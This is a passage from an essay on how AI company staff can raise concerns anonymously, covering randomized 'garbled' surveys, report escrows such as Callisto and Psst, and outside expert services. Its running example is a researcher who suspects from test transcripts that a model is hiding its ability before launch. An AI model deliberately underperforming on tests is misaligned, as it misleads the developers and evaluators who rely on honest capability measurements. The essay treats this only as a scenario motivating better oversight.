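| Type of harassment | Reported under the standard direct survey | Added by garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Leaving out the team and supervisor had no clear effect, and neither did the friendlier conversation. The first measure is the closest equivalent to removing identifying details from a report, but workers may have doubted that it protected them, since the interviewers had called them on numbers from the company's personnel department. All three measures together seemed to do more than the sum of their separate effects, but the evidence was convincing only for threats.

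The explanation of garbling also assured workers that the system was safe, and that assurance alone might have made them more willing to report harassment. To check, the interviewers asked everyone, without garbling, another sensitive question: whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes", so they seem to have responded to the garbling itself. Confusion also explains little of the increase in reports. About 9% of workers in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", garbling still raised reporting of each type of harassment by between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

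It is harder to know whether the additional reports were true. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody falsely reported harassment, which is reasonable where reporting brings shame. But garbling protects people who falsely answer "yes" out of spite as well as those who answer honestly, and nobody can investigate a "yes" that the system may have generated.

Workers also had to trust that the system changed answers as promised. One interviewer failed to follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers threw out her 101 interviews. A developer's staff would have good reason to ask that an outside body run such a survey, and many of them could inspect the code. The registry entry for *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* describes a follow-up study at several Bangladeshi factories that compares higher and lower rates of garbling. This comparison should help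 in choosing *q*.

### What a "yes" leaves out

A garbled survey can show that a problem exists, but not what it is. If 19% of 40 staff have a worry, those seven or eight people may each be worried about something different. The company can narrow this down by asking separate questions about tests, security and the launch schedule, but it won't learn about three particular transcripts this way.

The company can, however, use the result to decide whether to investigate further. If more than a set share of staff say "yes", it could ask every team for its unexplained test results before the launch. The researcher could then hand in her transcripts because she was asked for them, without accusing anyone. The company should announce this rule beforehand, because staff who expect nothing to happen have little reason to answer truthfully. If the chance that a true concern leads to action falls from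 50% to 20%, the threshold for saying "yes" rises from 18% to 35%, and the researcher says "no" again.

Garbling also works badly inside a single small team. If the system flips each "no" in a team of five with a 20% chance, it will record at least one "yes" 67% of the time even when nobody is worried. If it instead chooses exactly one person in advance whose "no" will be flipped, two recorded "yes" answers mean that someone really is worried, but the manager then has only two suspects.

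A larger group solves much of this. Suppose the developer surveys all 200 people who read transcripts before launches, and the system chooses exactly 40 in advance. If only the researcher is worried, there is an 80% chance that she is not among the 40, in which case the survey records 41 "yes" answers. The company knows somebody is worried, but each of the 41 has only about a 2% chance of being that person. One accidental "yes" would also produce a count of 41, so the company should treat that count as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof of a problem.

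Repeating the survey weakens the protection. If the system makes a fresh random choice each time, someone who always answers "no" has less than a 1% chance of three recorded "yes" answers in a row, so an employee with three almost certainly did answer "yes". The outside body could reduce this risk by passing on only totals and destroying the individual answers after each round.

### Reports that wait for a match

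An escrow preserves the details that a survey loses. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed one for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A student describes what a professor did and deposits the account with an independent agent. The agent forwards it to the authorities only when somebody else has deposited a complaint about the same professor. When the student makes her deposit, she doesn't know whether anyone else has complained, but she knows the authorities won't receive her complaint alone.

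The main purpose is to help people who would support a complaint but don't dare make the first one. It may also help people who are unsure what they experienced. A student who wonders whether a hug was inappropriate may feel much surer once she learns that another student objected to the same behavior. Ayres and Unkovic extend the idea to "suspicion escrows", for people who fear they have misread a situation. In the 1968 smoke-filled room experiment, each worried student could have learned from such a system that another was worried too.

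Matching reports are also more credible if the second reporter could not have copied the first. Two reporters could still collude, and an escrow may make collusion harder to spot, but an investigator can check whether they know each other.

But some people who would have reported openly will use the escrow instead, and some of their reports will never match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this using rates based on guesses from professors and students they asked informally. In their main example, 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow. Offering one raised the chance that a harassing professor faced an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, although nearly 75% of deposits never found a match. This assumed that only 5% of the victims who would have complained openly switched to the escrow, and the gain disappeared when about 30% of them switched.

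When 70% of victims would have complained openly, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%. Requiring three matching complaints instead of two also made the results worse, because 97% of deposits then stayed sealed. The percentages are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them, but an escrow generally seems most useful where few people speak up and several know about the same problem.

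The Bangladesh survey suggests that the second condition may often fail. When one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8% chance that another worker in the same team did. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that escrows are unlikely to help such isolated victims. However, their estimate is based on about seven workers with garbled answers in each team, and those teams had 53 workers on average. At the overall rate of 7.7%, a team of that size would contain about four victims. An escrow open to everyone could therefore find many more matches than the 8% figure implies.

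### Nine days is a short time to wait

The researcher needs a match before the launch. If each of her four teammates has a 10% chance of depositing a report in the next nine days, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will, so her warning would probably still be sealed when the model went on sale.

Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor release her report at any time without waiting for a match. For a concern tied to a launch, setting a release date at the start would be safer. The researcher could ask the agent to hold her report for four days and then pass it on even without a match, which would leave five days for somebody to rerun the test. This helps only if she is prepared to report alone, but she may find that easier to decide in advance than on the day.

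The agent could also disclose how many reports it holds without opening them. Ayres and Unkovic imagine seven complaints against seven different professors in one mathematics department. None matches another, but the total might still justify action by the university. An agent might tell an AI developer's board that it holds six sealed concerns about the next launch, and the board could then ask for an outside review. A company with very few depositors would have to be careful that the count didn't expose someone.

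Ayres and Unkovic would bar people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two, partly to stop them from testing whether anyone else has complained. Technical concerns probably need a different rule. The researcher may discover tomorrow that a formatting error explains her transcripts, and the agent should let her say so.

### When two people make the same mistake

As with the signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse, two matching reports are much weaker evidence if a single cause explains both. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her concern is real, and that a colleague working on a different test is four times as likely to report something similar if it is real as if it isn't. If the colleague does report something similar, the chance rises to 50%. But if both relied on a logging tool that cuts off long answers, the colleague would report the same pattern whether or not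 the model was hiding its ability, so the chance stays at 20%.

This differs from collusion because both people are honest and may never have spoken. The agent can reduce the problem by asking each person which test run they looked at, which tools they used, and whether anyone told them about the problem they reported. A match should also lead to a quick check, such as reading the original model output, before anyone delays a launch. If the check reveals a broken logging tool, the reports have still led to something worth fixing.

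### From Callisto to Psst

Callisto applied the idea to reports of sexual assault. Its encrypted vault was designed for college students and matches reports by unique identifiers of the perpetrator, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Two reports that identify the same man match even if they are worded entirely differently. Evaluating such a service requires comparing what its users did with what they would have done without it. Counting deposits or matches isn't enough, because some users would have complained openly anyway.

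A technical worry has no such identifier. Two researchers may see the same behavior, and one may write that the model is hiding its ability while the other writes that its answers look badly formatted. Whoever designs an escrow for AI staff therefore has to decide how similar two reports must be to count as a match.

Psst, a non-profit modeled loosely on Callisto, opened a digital safe for technology and government workers in January 2025. It addresses its appeal to AI company staff who are ["not 100% sure it's a big deal"](Psst).

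According to Psst, a person who opens the safe now has three choices. She can keep her information encrypted until another deposit matches it, and then talk to a lawyer. She can send it to Psst's lawyers at once. Or she can store a dated record that nobody else sees, in case she wants to act later. The third choice suits the researcher well if she expects the oddity to recur, because the record would show what she had noticed and when, but it would not warn anyone before the launch.

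At first, users picked their employer and the subject of their concern from lists, and Psst's lawyers looked for matches. Both people had to consent before Psst put them in touch, TIME reported. Psst's staff were still matching deposits themselves in August 2025, while the organization developed an algorithm to do it (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). Depositors therefore have to trust the people who run the safe.

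A lab at Harvard has built prototypes that would require less trust. Trapp explains the matching step in *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The depositor's device encrypts her report and splits it into fragments, which go to servers run by different organizations. The servers release their fragments only when enough reports carry the same labels. Until then, the recipient can't reassemble and read a report, and no single administrator can open one.

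The prototype matches reports by company and type of issue, because nobody can read the reports to compare their contents. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of a type. At a company with thousands of staff, two reports with that label may describe unrelated problems. Narrower labels would prevent false matches but also miss real ones. A lawyer who reads both reports can judge much better whether they match, but letting a lawyer read them weakens secrecy.

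In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, including 55 deposits in a test version of the safe, and found at least one match, GIJN reported. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. These figures cover technology companies and government together, so they don't show how many people at AI developers used the safe.

The number of matches should rise quickly if use grows. If 55 deposits were spread at random across 50 employers and ten subjects, about three pairs would match. With 110 deposits, about 12 pairs would match, because doubling the deposits roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. A small escrow can therefore look like a failure for some time before it becomes useful.

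### Asking an outsider without breaking a promise

The confidentiality duties that AI staff owe their employers also limit what they can tell an outside service. Psst addresses this by involving lawyers. Anyone who asks Psst to contact her confirms that she is seeking legal advice, which is meant to make what she tells Psst privileged. But in early 2025, a lawyer held a key that could decrypt deposits, and TIME pointed out that an opponent could sue Psst to try to get the key. Privilege also doesn't necessarily entitle an employee to copy her company's files. The researcher would be safer describing her concern in general terms and asking the lawyer what more she may share.

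AIWI's Third Opinion avoids most of the problem by asking for a question instead of evidence. OAISIS (2024), as AIWI was then called, launched the service after what it described as a year of research, which found that the lack of a trusted, neutral resource was a major obstacle. The service vets each question before sending it to an expert, and questions can concern anything from technical safety to lobbying. The launch announcement came too early to include figures on use. Employees would also benefit from knowing how quickly the experts usually reply.

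A good answer could help the researcher more than a match, because it might point her to a common logging fault that she can check herself. But the expert can't examine the three transcripts, and a question specific enough to be useful may reveal which company is about to launch a model.

A developer could make it much safer to consult an outsider by naming a few independent experts, having them sign confidentiality agreements, and giving staff written permission to show them test results without asking a manager first. The researcher could then send all three transcripts to one of these experts and might have an answer before the launch.
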